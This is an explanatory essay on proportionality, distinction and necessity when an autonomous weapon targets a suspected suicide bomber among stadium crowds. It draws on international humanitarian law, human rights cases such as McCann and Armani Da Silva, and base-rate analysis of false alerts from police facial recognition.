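# Collateral harm and proportionality when an autonomous weapon targets a single attacker near civilians

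## The case to be judged: one attacker, civilians close by

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Using one against a person in a crowd raises an old ethical question about how much harm, if any, is permissible to people near a legitimate target. A soldier or police marksman judges this while looking at the scene. With an autonomous weapon, no one approves each shot, so people must either decide how much harm to allow before they activate it or leave that decision to the machine. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons for more than a decade. At a conference in Geneva in late 2026, they gave an expert group two more years to work on an agreement and left open whether it would be legally binding, Anews reported.

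This section uses an invented case to simplify the problem. Fifty thousand people are entering a stadium. A weapon mounted above the gates scans them, selects one man as a suicide bomber, and can kill him with a single shot. No guard reviews the selection or fires the weapon. If the man is a bomber and the bomb goes off, it will kill 50 people. He is walking in a dense queue, so the shot also endangers the people beside and behind him. Real operators would rarely know how many people a bomb would kill, and they might not know whether there was a bomb.

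### The terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon above is close to the US Department of Defense's, which Zając (2023) adopts in *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains how such a weapon selects a target in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or some other signal, and the weapon fires when the signal matches a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly whom, when or where it will strike. Landmines count as crude autonomous weapons on this definition, and so do automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Software that only recommends targets to a person does not count. If a guard looked at a screen and decided to fire,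 the stadium gun would not be an autonomous weapon, although the danger to the queue would be the same.

Distinction is the requirement to direct attacks only at legitimate targets, never at civilians. It appears in article 48 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under article 50, a population remains civilian even when it includes some non-civilians, so one fighter in a queue does not make the queue a target. Under article 51, a side keeps its duties towards civilians even when its enemy shelters among them.

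In ethics, a natural explanation for who may be targeted is liability. People are liable when, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be harmed in defence of others. A man who has set out to blow up spectators has lost that right, at least for the purpose of stopping him, but the woman in front of him, with a similar rucksack and the same kind of ticket, has not. Liability depends on what a person has done, so a match with a target profile is at best evidence of liability.

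Necessity requires that no less harmful means would work. If two guards could seize the bomber before he reached the switch, killing him would be unnecessary, even if the street were otherwise empty. Miller (2025) points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that in war, what counts as military necessity often cannot be precisely defined.

Proportionality concerns everyone else in the queue. It requires that expected collateral harm, meaning unintended but foreseeable harm to people or things that are not the target, not be excessive in relation to the good the attack is expected to secure. The legal version, Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, prohibits as indiscriminate any attack expected to kill or hurt civilians incidentally, or to damage their property, if the total harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts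 and Doswald-Beck, in the ICRC's study of customary law, record almost the same wording as Rule 14, a customary norm that applies in wars between states and in civil wars.

The term "military advantage" does not fit well when the aim is to save the lives of 50 football supporters. Zając takes the legal wording as the basic statement of the ethical principle too, while leaving open whether ethics is stricter. That seems reasonable for a battlefield, but a stadium is different. The ICRC leaves law enforcement out of its analysis, and Miller's policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) assumes that using autonomous weapons for law enforcement in an orderly country at peace would be morally unacceptable. Whether the standards of war apply at a stadium at all is a separate dispute. The structure of the judgement can still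 be described by replacing "military advantage" with "the good to be secured".

### The three parts of the judgement

Zając divides a proportionality judgement into an estimate of collateral harm, an estimate of the advantage, and a decision on whether the harm is excessive.

Estimating collateral harm means predicting what a particular weapon will do around a particular target, at a particular place and time. Zając gives an example close to the stadium case, asking whether a sniper's missed shot could hit a civilian behind the intended target. For the gun above the gates, the estimate would have to cover a miss, a bullet that passes through the bomber's body, and a ricochet off the turnstile. It would also have to cover panic, because the ICRC counts indirect harm if the attack causes it and it is reasonably foreseeable, and a crush at the gates after a gunshot is easy to foresee.

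The benefit of an attack is usually harder to estimate than the harm. Military advantage has to be concrete and direct, which excludes hopes about the general course of a war, but even with that limit Zając thinks it can almost never be calculated. Commanders can often estimate roughly how many people an attack will kill, but seldom how many it will save. The stadium case is artificial mainly because it gives this second number. Even then, 50 is the most lives the shot could save. If the man is certainly a bomber and the shot has an 80 per cent chance of stopping him before he sets off the bomb, the expected saving is 0.8 × 50, or 40 lives. Doubt about whether he is a bomber at all would also have to be taken into account, and it raises problems that multiplying by a probability does not settle.

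Someone then has to decide whether the harm is excessive, a word whose meaning lawyers and philosophers dispute. This decision requires a moral comparison as well as the two estimates. Miller contrasts it with the rules of chess, which anyone can apply without moral judgement because the board, pieces and permitted moves are fixed. Whether a risk to civilians is proportionate depends partly on what is morally at stake in the battle, which no rulebook specifies in advance.

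Zając argues that different people can do the separate parts of a proportionality judgement, and software can estimate the harm, without making the final judgement any less valid; commanders already rely on estimates by analysts. If he is right, asking whether a machine can judge proportionality is too broad, because a machine might be good at predicting where a bullet will go but no help in deciding whether a spectator's death would be excessive.

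### What people could know before the shot

The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the treaty mean that proportionality is judged by what the attacker had reason to believe before the attack, not by the outcome. Imagine the same bomber in the same queue at ten stadiums, with the same gun used against him each time and a sound estimate that one shot in ten will kill a bystander. At nine stadiums only the bomber dies, and at the tenth a spectator dies. The proportionality judgement was the same in all ten cases, so if it was right in the nine, it was also right in the tenth. Likewise, firing wildly into the queue would be disproportionate even if every bullet hit a wall.

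*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which argues that many autonomous weapons are lawful, traces this approach to the Hostages Case, a war crimes judgment. The resulting standard, the "Rendulic Rule", judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. It may therefore require different things of a pilot and an infantryman dealing with the same wounded enemy, because the infantryman can see and hear him.

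Attackers also have a duty to find out what they can, so this does not permit them to stay ignorant. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The organisers of the stadium's defence could not excuse a death by saying they had never checked how closely people queue.

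An autonomous weapon also lengthens the time between the assessment and the strike. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since that is the last point at which a human assessment has to occur. The user must therefore foresee every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. An assessment made at noon, when the gates are empty, must still hold for a shot at three o'clock, when thousands of people are waiting there. Fixing limits beforehand is one proposed way to deal with this delay.

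### When the judgement is needed

Many attacks do not need this kind of proportionality judgement. An attack needs one only when civilians are close enough for it to harm them and precautions cannot remove the risk.

*Proportionality*, an entry by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, limits the principle of proportionality to attacks that are aimed at lawful targets and expected to cause incidental civilian harm. According to the ICRC, militaries use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, for example, has no civilians near its target. At a stadium gate, incidental civilian harm is to be expected from the moment the gates open, so the principle applies.

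According to the ICRC's 2018 report on an expert meeting about proportionality, incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if those launching the attack took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Saving more lives than the attack takes therefore does not make up for skipping a feasible precaution. At the stadium, precautions might include waiting until the man steps clear of the queue, firing from an angle that would send the bullet into the ground, or using a round that does not pass through a body. Waiting is also risky, because the man may reach the crowd inside. Any harm to bystanders still expected after these precautions must be weighed in the proportionality judgement.

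Article 51(5)(b) has no exemption for attacks on one person, since these can also harm bystanders. Aiming at one person does help, because it allows a small weapon, and a rifle bullet endangers fewer people than a bomb dropped on a building. But the danger to bystanders still depends on where they stand and what the bullet does. A lone bomber in a queue has people beside him, and the weapon may still have no clear line of fire or safe moment to shoot.

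An autonomous weapon raises a further problem, because there is a single identified target only at the instant of the shot. When the user activates the weapon, nobody has picked out anyone in the stadium. Any of the 50,000 people there might match the target profile, and each has different people nearby. The user is like someone who lays a single mine without knowing who will set it off or who will be close by.

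### Four bad outcomes

The ICRC's online casebook on the law of war addresses whether a target is lawful before it addresses the harm around the target. Keeping to that order prevents much confusion about what went wrong when someone dies at the gates.

Suppose first that the man is a bomber and the bullet kills the woman beside him. Her death is collateral harm, which falls under proportionality and the duty to take precautions. The shot could be justified if the expected harm was not excessive and nobody could have reduced it further, even though she had done nothing to lose her right to live.

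If the weapon instead selects a man with a bulky coat and no bomb, the failure is one of distinction. He is as innocent as the woman in the queue, but his death is not collateral harm because he was the target rather than someone near it. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it makes no exception when the suspected bomb is large. Miller gives a comparable example, in which a weapon misidentifies a civilian vehicle as an enemy one and destroys it with no chance for a human controller to intervene.

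The border is less settled than this suggests. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that using anti-tank weapons that might strike civilian construction vehicles by mistake could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage. The ICRC would call it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The essay has a point, since human soldiers also misidentify targets and banning every possible error would ban fighting. But its test weighs expected wrong selections in the same way as collateral harm, so a weapon could shoot innocent spectators fairly often and still pass if the bombs it stopped were large enough.

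The weapon can also fail by never selecting the bomber, or by firing without stopping him, and then 50 people die. This failure need not breach distinction, necessity or proportionality, because those principles restrict shooting and never require it, though whoever undertook to protect the crowd may have failed in that duty. Misses still matter to proportionality because they reduce the expected benefit of using the weapon. A gun that seldom stops a bomber in time offers little benefit to weigh against the danger to the queue, and a shot that kills a bystander and leaves the bomber able to press the switch achieves nothing.

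Finally, the shot itself may set off the bomb. Anyone who fires at a man wearing explosives can foresee this, even without intending it, so the resulting deaths are collateral harm and belong in the proportionality estimate. Precautions and necessity also apply, since another aiming point or another means of stopping him might avoid the blast. Counting the deaths is awkward. If the bomb kills the same 50 people a minute earlier than the bomber planned, the shot has made little difference to them and has saved no one. If it kills 12 people in a thin part of the queue instead of 50 inside, fewer people die, but some of the 12 may have been in no danger until the shot moved the explosion to them.

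## Which standard applies: war, policing and the need to kill

Soldiers in a war may attack an enemy fighter because he is an enemy fighter, even if he is doing nothing dangerous at the time, but police may not kill a suspect merely because of his status or criminal record. Either standard could apply to the bomber at the stadium gate, and a shot that is lawful under the war standard can be a wrongful killing under the policing standard.

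### Two standards for one shot

The ICRC's *The use of force in armed conflicts* (2013) reports on a meeting at which 22 experts tried to find the border between the rules of war and the rules for law enforcement. The rules of war allow soldiers to kill a legitimate target, while the rules for law enforcement require officials to capture a suspect rather than kill him unless he poses an imminent threat to life, and permit fewer incidental deaths. The rules of war apply only where there is an armed conflict and the use of force is connected with it. If the country is at peace, the rules for law enforcement therefore apply to the stadium gun, even if it belongs to the military.

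In a civil war the answer is less clear, because a member of an armed group is usually also a criminal under domestic law. The organisers gave the experts hard cases, including a fighter asleep on his own and fighters mingling with rioters. Even in a civil war, there is a good argument for using the policing standard at a stadium, because the authorities control the gates, can search people and post guards, and have invited the spectators in. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned against the opposite approach of treating the whole world as one permanent battlefield. He also expected autonomous weapons to have difficulty meeting the stricter rules that apply outside war.

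Christof Heyns, a human rights investigator, set out those stricter rules in a 2014 United Nations report. Police may use lethal force only when it is unavoidable, only as much as the aim requires, and only against someone who presents an immediate threat. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of increasing force, with proportionality limiting how far up the police may climb. They may kill intentionally only to save life, so they must let a fleeing thief escape if he endangers nobody and shooting is the only way to stop him.

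Proportionality has a wider meaning in policing than in the law of war. A commander weighs the expected harm to civilians, but the death of the enemy fighter does not count against the attack. Police must also justify the force they use on the suspect. Bystanders get more protection too, at least in Europe, where Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits only force that is "absolutely necessary" for a short list of purposes. The rule covers unintended deaths as well as deliberate ones.

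Suppose the man at the gate belongs to an armed group fighting the government. If he comes to the stadium without a bomb the day before the match to look at the entrances, the war standard may allow the gun to kill him, while the policing standard requires an arrest. If he comes back wearing the bomb, but with both hands full and two guards beside him, police must let the guards seize him if they can do so in time. Many lawyers think soldiers would have no such duty towards an enemy fighter. Once he has his thumb on the switch and nobody can reach him, both standards may allow the shot, though they can still differ on how much danger to the queue is acceptable.

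The war standard is also hard to apply at a stadium. A bomber dressed as a fan wears no uniform, so the weapon would have to infer that he is a fighter from signs that he is carrying a bomb. If he has no bomb, he is probably not a fighter either, and the war standard would then not permit an attack on him.

### What the shot has to achieve

In war, collateral harm is weighed against military advantage. Killing a trained bomb-maker provides some advantage even if his bomb today is a dud. Under the policing standard, killing him when the police know the bomb is a dud achieves nothing that can be weighed against that harm. Protecting the stadium building and deterring other bombers do not count either.

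When harm and benefit are both counted in lives, the benefit of the shot is the number of lives it would be expected to save beyond the best alternative. The earlier figure of 40 lives, for a shot with an 80 per cent chance of stopping the bomber, assumes that the only alternative is to do nothing. If the guards have a 70 per cent chance of stopping him, they would be expected to save 35 lives, so the shot adds only five. Those five lives have to be weighed against the danger the bullet creates for the queue, minus any danger a struggle would create.

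The example also shows that necessity is not always a yes-or-no test. If a gentler method works 70 per cent of the time and a shot works 80 per cent, it is unclear whether the gentler method "would do". A strict reading allows the shot because the gentler method is less reliable. That seems too permissive if the difference is tiny and the shot is very likely to kill someone. But an overly cautious reading would let 50 people die because a guard had a slim chance of grabbing a wrist.

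The choice of standard also affects which ammunition is legal. According to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016), riot control agents and expanding bullets are the only police weapons and ammunition that the law explicitly bans in combat. Expanding bullets cause worse wounds but are less likely to pass through the bomber and hit the person behind him. Police at a crowded gate may therefore be able to use a round that is safer for bystanders but illegal for soldiers.

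### McCann and the missing detonator

*McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is a real case close to the stadium example. In early 1988, the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, was planning a bombing in Gibraltar. They expected it at a changing of the guard on Tuesday 8 March. The British government sent soldiers from the SAS, an army special forces unit, to help the local police arrest the bombers.

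The soldiers' superiors told them that a car bomb was in place and that any of the three suspects could detonate it by pressing a button on a hidden radio device. They also said that the suspects were probably armed and would probably detonate the bomb if challenged. On 6 March, two soldiers confronted Daniel McCann and Mairead Farrell, saw hand movements that they took for an attempt to press the button, and shot them both. Seconds later, two other soldiers shot Sean Savage after he moved his arm towards his jacket pocket. Eight bullets hit Farrell, five hit McCann and 16 hit Savage.

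None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, so they could not have blown anyone up at the moment they died. But they had been planning an attack, and investigators later found their explosives in Spain. Jean Charles de Menezes, by contrast, was an innocent passer-by whom London police killed in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber.

The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. It held that force can be justified if it rests on an honest belief, held for good reasons at the time, even if the belief turns out to be false. All 19 judges agreed that the soldiers' actions did not in themselves violate the right to life.

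However, the court found by ten votes to nine that the operation as a whole did violate the right to life. The authorities had photographs of the suspects, knew their aliases and had an arrest team near the border, but still let them into Gibraltar. They had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong, for example that the suspects had come only to look around two days before the parade. The bomb-disposal adviser had looked at the car from outside, noticed that its aerial seemed out of place and reported a "suspect car bomb", but the soldiers understood that there definitely was one. The soldiers had also learned to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

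The nine dissenting judges accused the majority of judging with hindsight. They argued that the authorities had to act on incomplete information, and that turning the suspects back at the border could have left them free to try again. This objection is reasonable for the border decision, where the right choice was not obvious, but weaker for the briefing, because the authorities could distinguish a suspected bomb from a confirmed one without hindsight.

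### What the judgment implies for designers

The judgment concerns the responsibility of a state, and the court was not considering machines. But applying it to an autonomous weapon raises a difficulty, because the soldiers' honest belief protected them, and a gun above a gate has no belief that a court could find honest or reasonable. If the gun kills a man who has no bomb, a court would have to look to the people who designed it, chose its target profile and switched it on.

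Designers can reproduce the faults in Gibraltar quite closely. Suppose a scanner puts the chance that a man is carrying a bomb at 70 per cent, and another part of the system labels anyone above 60 per cent a "bomber". The gun then receives a suspicion as a certainty, much as the soldiers did. A routine that fires until the target stops moving repeats the other fault, unless the system checks between shots whether he is still a threat. Designers could keep the original probability available up to the decision to fire, and could program the gun to stop if new evidence suggests the man is not a threat.

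The soldiers' rules of engagement allowed them to fire only if they reasonably believed that someone was endangering life and there was "no other way to prevent this". The court raised few objections to those rules. But good written rules would not be enough, because a machine could follow the same instruction perfectly and still kill the wrong person if its information was bad.

Designers also have less excuse than the officers in Gibraltar, who, as the dissenting judges stressed, were under the pressure of a live operation. A company building a stadium gun may have years to consider what happens when the scanner is wrong. Heyns draws a similar lesson from McCann in the United Nations report, arguing that the state must take precautions well before anyone is deciding whether to shoot, because by then it is often too late to rescue the situation. At a stadium, that might mean searching bags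 several streets away, where the crowd is thinner and a guard has time to talk to a nervous man.

### Does a machine need to kill?

The court excused honest mistakes because a stricter rule would burden police and soldiers unrealistically and might get them killed. That concern for their lives does not apply to an autonomous gun. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University, builds an argument on this difference. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, he begins by granting nearly everything that supporters of autonomous weapons claim. He accepts that the machines aim better than people, process information faster and never shoot out of anger or fear. He also accepts that they can move closer and wait for certainty before firing, because nobody has to protect their own life first.

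Wood then argues that a machine with these advantages could usually stop an enemy by wounding him, for instance with a bullet through the knee, and that killing is wrong when it is unnecessary. He thinks that designing the machine to kill would probably also be illegal, because article 35 of Additional Protocol I bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, so he puts the burden on governments to show that lethality brings a real advantage. He objects to lethality rather than autonomy, and in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (2022) he even recommends sending autonomous weapons to countries under attack.

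The moral argument is stronger than the legal one. The old treaties that Wood cites banned weapons such as exploding bullets, which made death almost inevitable. An ordinary rifle round does not become that kind of weapon because a computer aims it. Wood also concedes that if lethal machines fought better, necessity alone would not rule them out.

Wood's argument is strongest for killings that people commit because they fear for their own lives. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot the driver of a car that fails to stop, because he could be dead by the time he is sure about the driver. A robot could hold its fire and let the car hit it. At the stadium, though, the spectators are the ones in danger, and being willing to lose the gun does not give the woman beside the bomber any more time.

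A machine that could move would help more. A robot could walk up to the man, hold his arms or put its body between him and the queue, risking damage to itself to protect people. A gun fixed above the gate can only shoot or not shoot. Anyone who defends such a gun by saying that machines need not protect themselves should explain why they did not build a robot that could restrain or block the attacker.

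### When would anything less fail?

A bomber shot in the knee could still use his hands. Hitting the arm that holds the switch might work, but he may have another switch or use his other hand. The soldiers in Gibraltar said they kept firing until the suspects were physically incapable of setting off a bomb, which is much harder to achieve than taking a man out of a fight. The court still doubted whether anyone had trained them to consider wounding, and a machine with very good aim might have more chances to wound rather than kill.

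Waiting can give the man time to move clear of the queue and allow a closer look, which might show whether he has a bomb. But it fails if he is already reaching for the switch.

Evacuation works best against a bomb that stays where it is. In Gibraltar, the police had planned to clear a 200-metre radius, but they had not distributed the plan to other officers, and they began to cordon off the car only 20 minutes after the adviser reported it. Clearing a stadium would take much longer than a bomber needs to detonate his device, and the announcement would alert him that someone had noticed. The evacuation could also pack people together at the exits.

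Killing the man may also fail to prevent the explosion. It doesn't stop a timer or an accomplice with a remote control, and if the bomb goes off when he releases a switch, shooting him sets it off. The shot is necessary only if the bomb is real, he has to act to detonate it, he is about to do so, and nobody can stop him in time with less force. Such cases are possible, but they are a small part of what people imagine when they hear "suicide bomber".

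Wood suggests that the machine request a person's permission when killing might be necessary. If nobody answers in time, it may still act, but only in a way that is not expected to kill. He accepts that some civilians could die as a result, but expects fewer deaths overall. At the gate, the person might have two seconds to reply. Wood says the operator could instead give blanket permission in advance. That solves the timing problem but loses most of the benefit of asking, because the weapon would still kill autonomously and the operator would have given permission without looking at the man in the queue.

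### Must the threat be imminent?

Heyns defines an imminent threat as "a matter of seconds, not hours". The limit is so short mainly because time usually creates alternatives. If a man plans to bomb a match next week, police can arrest him at home, and he may change his mind. Evidence also tends to improve as an attack gets closer.

Sometimes the last chance to stop an attack comes before the attack is imminent. If police are about to lose sight of a man driving away with a bomb, waiting an hour may mean that nobody finds him again until it explodes. But judging such cases by necessity alone means relying on predictions about what he will do and what the police could still manage, and in Gibraltar such predictions were badly wrong. For a machine that will act on predictions thousands of times, it is safer to allow force only when an attack is seconds away, even though this will occasionally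 be the wrong rule.

A remote detonator makes the limit less useful. If the soldiers' briefing had been correct, the three suspects could have killed many people within seconds at any point during their walk around Gibraltar. Imminence then depends almost entirely on whether the person has a working device and intends to use it now.

A machine could do part of this well. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react, while a rifle bullet travelling at 800 metres a second covers 50 metres in about a sixteenth of a second. A fast system could therefore watch a suspicious movement for longer than a person could before firing, and perhaps see that the suspect is pulling a phone from a pocket.

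Speed would not have solved the problem in McCann. Other witnesses confirmed some of the movements the soldiers reported, so a system could have measured those movements accurately and still misinterpreted them. A person startled by armed men may reach for a bag for many reasons. Guarini and Bello argued in 2012 that telling fighters from civilians often requires working out what people are thinking. Wood, who cites them, doubted that machines could do this reliably. Newer systems may be better at reading behaviour, but they still need evidence that distinguishes a man about to press a switch from one who is frightened.

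When an operator turns on the stadium gun, no one is seconds away from detonating anything. If the gun may fire only at an imminent threat, it has to identify that threat itself, because nobody else can make the judgement at the right time.

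## Has the right person been selected?

Suppose the scanner on the gun above the gates flags 99 of every 100 bombers who walk past and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. Anyone it flags is still almost certainly innocent, because so few of the people entering a stadium are bombers.

### Why most alerts would be false

The base rate is how common real attackers are among the people the system examines. If one of the 50,000 people entering is a bomber, the other 49,999 produce about 50 false alerts (49,999 × 0.001). The system has a 0.99 chance of flagging the bomber, so the chance that a flagged person is the bomber is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 50), or about 1.9 per cent. A gun that fired at every alert would kill about 50 innocent people, as many as the bomb would.

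Even this overstates how reliable an alert is, because it assumes that there is a bomber at the match. If a bomber comes to one event in 10,000 and the scanner produces about 50 false alerts at every event, there will be about 500,000 false alerts for each real bomber. The chance that a flagged person is a bomber is then about two in a million.

Even if the scanner never missed a bomber, the chance that a flagged person is the one bomber present would rise only from 1.94 to 1.96 per cent. To make alerts trustworthy, designers would have to reduce the number of innocent people the scanner flags.

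### What further evidence adds

An alert is 990 times as likely for a bomber as for an innocent spectator (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so it multiplies the odds that a person is a bomber by 990. Further evidence multiplies the odds again by its own ratio, provided it is independent of the alert. If half of all bombers turn away when they see a guard, but only 5 per cent of innocent people do, seeing a flagged man turn away multiplies the odds by ten.

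A visible device, such as wires running to a switch in the man's hand, is much stronger evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of bombers have a visible device, while one innocent person in 100,000 carries something that looks like one. Seeing such an object would multiply the odds that the man is a bomber by 80,000. These ratios are invented, but they show how much depends on the base rate.

| Evidence against the person | Chance he is a bomber, if one is at this match | Chance he is a bomber, if one comes to one match in 10,000 |
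|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1.9% | 2 in a million |
| Alert, and he turns away from a guard | 17% | 20 in a million |
| Alert, and a visible device | 99.9% | 14% |
| Alert, turning away and a visible device | 99.99% | 61% |

The 14 per cent is surprisingly low because there would be at most one real bomber over 10,000 events, while about five of the 500,000 people wrongly flagged would also be carrying something that looked like a bomb.

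The figures in the lower rows are probably too high, because the signs may not be independent. A man with a medical pump under his coat might set off the scanner, have a tube showing at his waist and avoid the guards because he is tired of explaining the pump. A program that treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would calculate that he is almost certainly the attacker, even though the pump innocently explains all three.

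Reliable intelligence that a bomber is coming to this particular match can matter more than any of these signs, because it moves the calculation from the right-hand column towards the left. But intelligence can be wrong, as it was about the car bomb in Gibraltar.

### Error rates in police face recognition

Live facial recognition is probably the closest system in regular use that has public error figures. It compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts nearby officers when it finds a match. Police set a minimum similarity score between 0 and 1 for a match, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research service. A higher minimum produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people.

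The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment in London that year up to mid-October. The threshold was 0.64 throughout, and the watchlists mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 people. The entries add up to roughly 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts. The police recorded 17 of those alerts as false, which is about 0.6 per cent of alerts, or one false alert for about every 270,000 faces. They left about a dozen alerts unclassified and marked several dozen as true but unconfirmed, so the real share of false alerts may be somewhat higher.

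Western Australia had a higher error rate in a five-month trial in 2026. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* reports that the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and issued 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The government cited a false match rate of 0.00065 per cent, which is the share of all faces scanned that were wrongly flagged. Somebody deciding whether to act on an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about 3 per cent.

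Two London trials show the effect of the base rate. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at railway stations between February and July 2026 and received one alert, which was false. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past police cameras, also with one false alert, but Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a steady run of arrests. The false-alert rates were nearly the same. The most likely explanation for the difference in arrests is that many more people on the watchlist walked past the cameras in Croydon, though the two forces may also have used different lists.

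If the stadium scanner were as accurate as the London police cameras in avoiding false alerts, it would produce about 0.18 false alerts per match instead of 50. At a match with a bomber present, a flagged person would be the bomber about 84 per cent of the time. But if only one match in 10,000 had a bomber, a person flagged at any given match would still have only about a 0.05 per cent chance of being the bomber.

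The London records also cannot show whether a 99 per cent detection rate is realistic, because they cover only alerts and so omit any wanted man the cameras failed to recognise.

False alerts may also affect some groups more than others. In the year to September 2025, London's facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged ten people, and BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of them were black. The police said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system misidentifies black people more often, and anyone proposing to connect a gun to such a system would need to find out first.

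### Recognising a face and recognising an intention

Face recognition has the advantage that police can check a match against their photograph of the wanted man, and an officer can stop the person and ask who he is. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged that year, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them. In a worse case in 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson for around 30 minutes near London Bridge after a false match, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*, but they could still release him.

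A scanner can compare the face of the man in the queue with a photograph, but it has to infer his intention from signs such as a heavy coat, a fixed stare or a hand in a pocket. At a winter football match, thousands of innocent people show at least one of these. Engineers can test face recognition on huge numbers of photographs of people whose identity they know, whereas they have very few recordings of real suicide bombers in the minutes before an attack. They could hire actors, but actors would probably behave the way the engineers expect a bomber to.

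A man who set out to kill people may also change his mind at the turnstile without looking any different.

A face match would not settle whether the right person has been selected either. A similarity score does not prove who someone is, let alone that he is involved in a crime (*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, Eurasia Review, 2026). If the cameras correctly recognise a known member of an armed group, he is much more likely than other spectators to be carrying a bomb, and guards have good reason to search him. But he may be there only to watch the football. Face recognition could also miss a first-time bomber, who may not be on any watchlist.

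### Jean Charles de Menezes

People make these mistakes too. On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. On 21 July, another group tried to set off bombs on the transport network, but the bombs failed and the men escaped. Police found a gym membership card in one of the abandoned bags. The card led them to a suspect, Hussain Osman, and to a block of flats in south London. Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician, lived in another flat there.

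The police planned to stop people after they left the building, with a specialist firearms team ready to help. When de Menezes came out at about half past nine the next morning, the team had not arrived. The officer watching the door was relieving himself and did not film him, but suggested that someone else take a look.

Surveillance officers followed de Menezes onto a bus. He got off at Brixton, found the Underground station closed and got back on. Some officers thought he was trying to shake off anyone following him. The surveillance team did not have good photographs of Osman and never firmly identified de Menezes as Osman. When the control room asked how sure they were, as a percentage, an officer replied that he could not give a figure but thought it was the suspect. Senior officers in the control room came to believe that the surveillance team had identified de Menezes as Osman.

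The firearms officers reached Stockwell station after de Menezes had gone in. They ran down to the platform believing they were dealing with a suicide bomber. On the train, a surveillance officer pointed him out and pinned his arms to his sides, and two firearms officers shot him repeatedly in the head. He had no bomb and no connection with the attacks.

The officers became more certain as the suspicion passed from one to the next, although nobody had learned much more about him. His leaving that building was real evidence, since few Londoners lived there, but his innocent neighbours used the same door. Getting off the bus and back on was hardly evidence, because anyone who found the station closed might have done the same. It looked suspicious only to officers who already suspected him and did not know about the closure. A machine would repeat this error if it kept counting weak signs against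 a person it had already flagged.

Prosecutors did not charge any individual officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking health and safety law. De Menezes's cousin, Patricia Armani Da Silva, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that no individual had been prosecuted. She objected that English law allows someone who kills in self-defence to rely on an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one.

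In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), the court ruled against Da Silva by 13 votes to four. It held that the main question is whether the person who used force honestly and genuinely believed it was necessary. Whether he had good reasons matters mainly as evidence of whether the belief was genuine. This clarified the test in *McCann*, where the court had referred to a belief held for good reasons. The case concerned the investigation and the decision not to prosecute, so the court did not decide whether the killing itself had violated the right to life.

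The ruling is defensible as a rule about punishment, because it would be harsh to imprison an officer for believing what his commanders told him. But it focuses on the person who fired, who may know less about the doubts than anyone else involved. The people who set up an autonomous weapon could also be sincere in their beliefs without having good enough evidence for them.

### Right on the facts and right on the evidence

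Philosophers often say that whether shooting de Menezes was wrong, or was justified but turned out terribly, depends on the sense of "wrong". In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2022) applies Derek Parfit's distinction between two such senses to military commanders. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it is permissible given all the facts, including those nobody knows. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible supposing the facts are as the available evidence suggests.

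Chapa gives the example of a commander who can achieve an important aim in two ways. His evidence suggests that one will kill ten civilians and the other a hundred, so he chooses the first. Through no fault of his own, he has the two death tolls reversed, and a hundred people die. His choice was permissible given his evidence, even though the facts made it impermissible.

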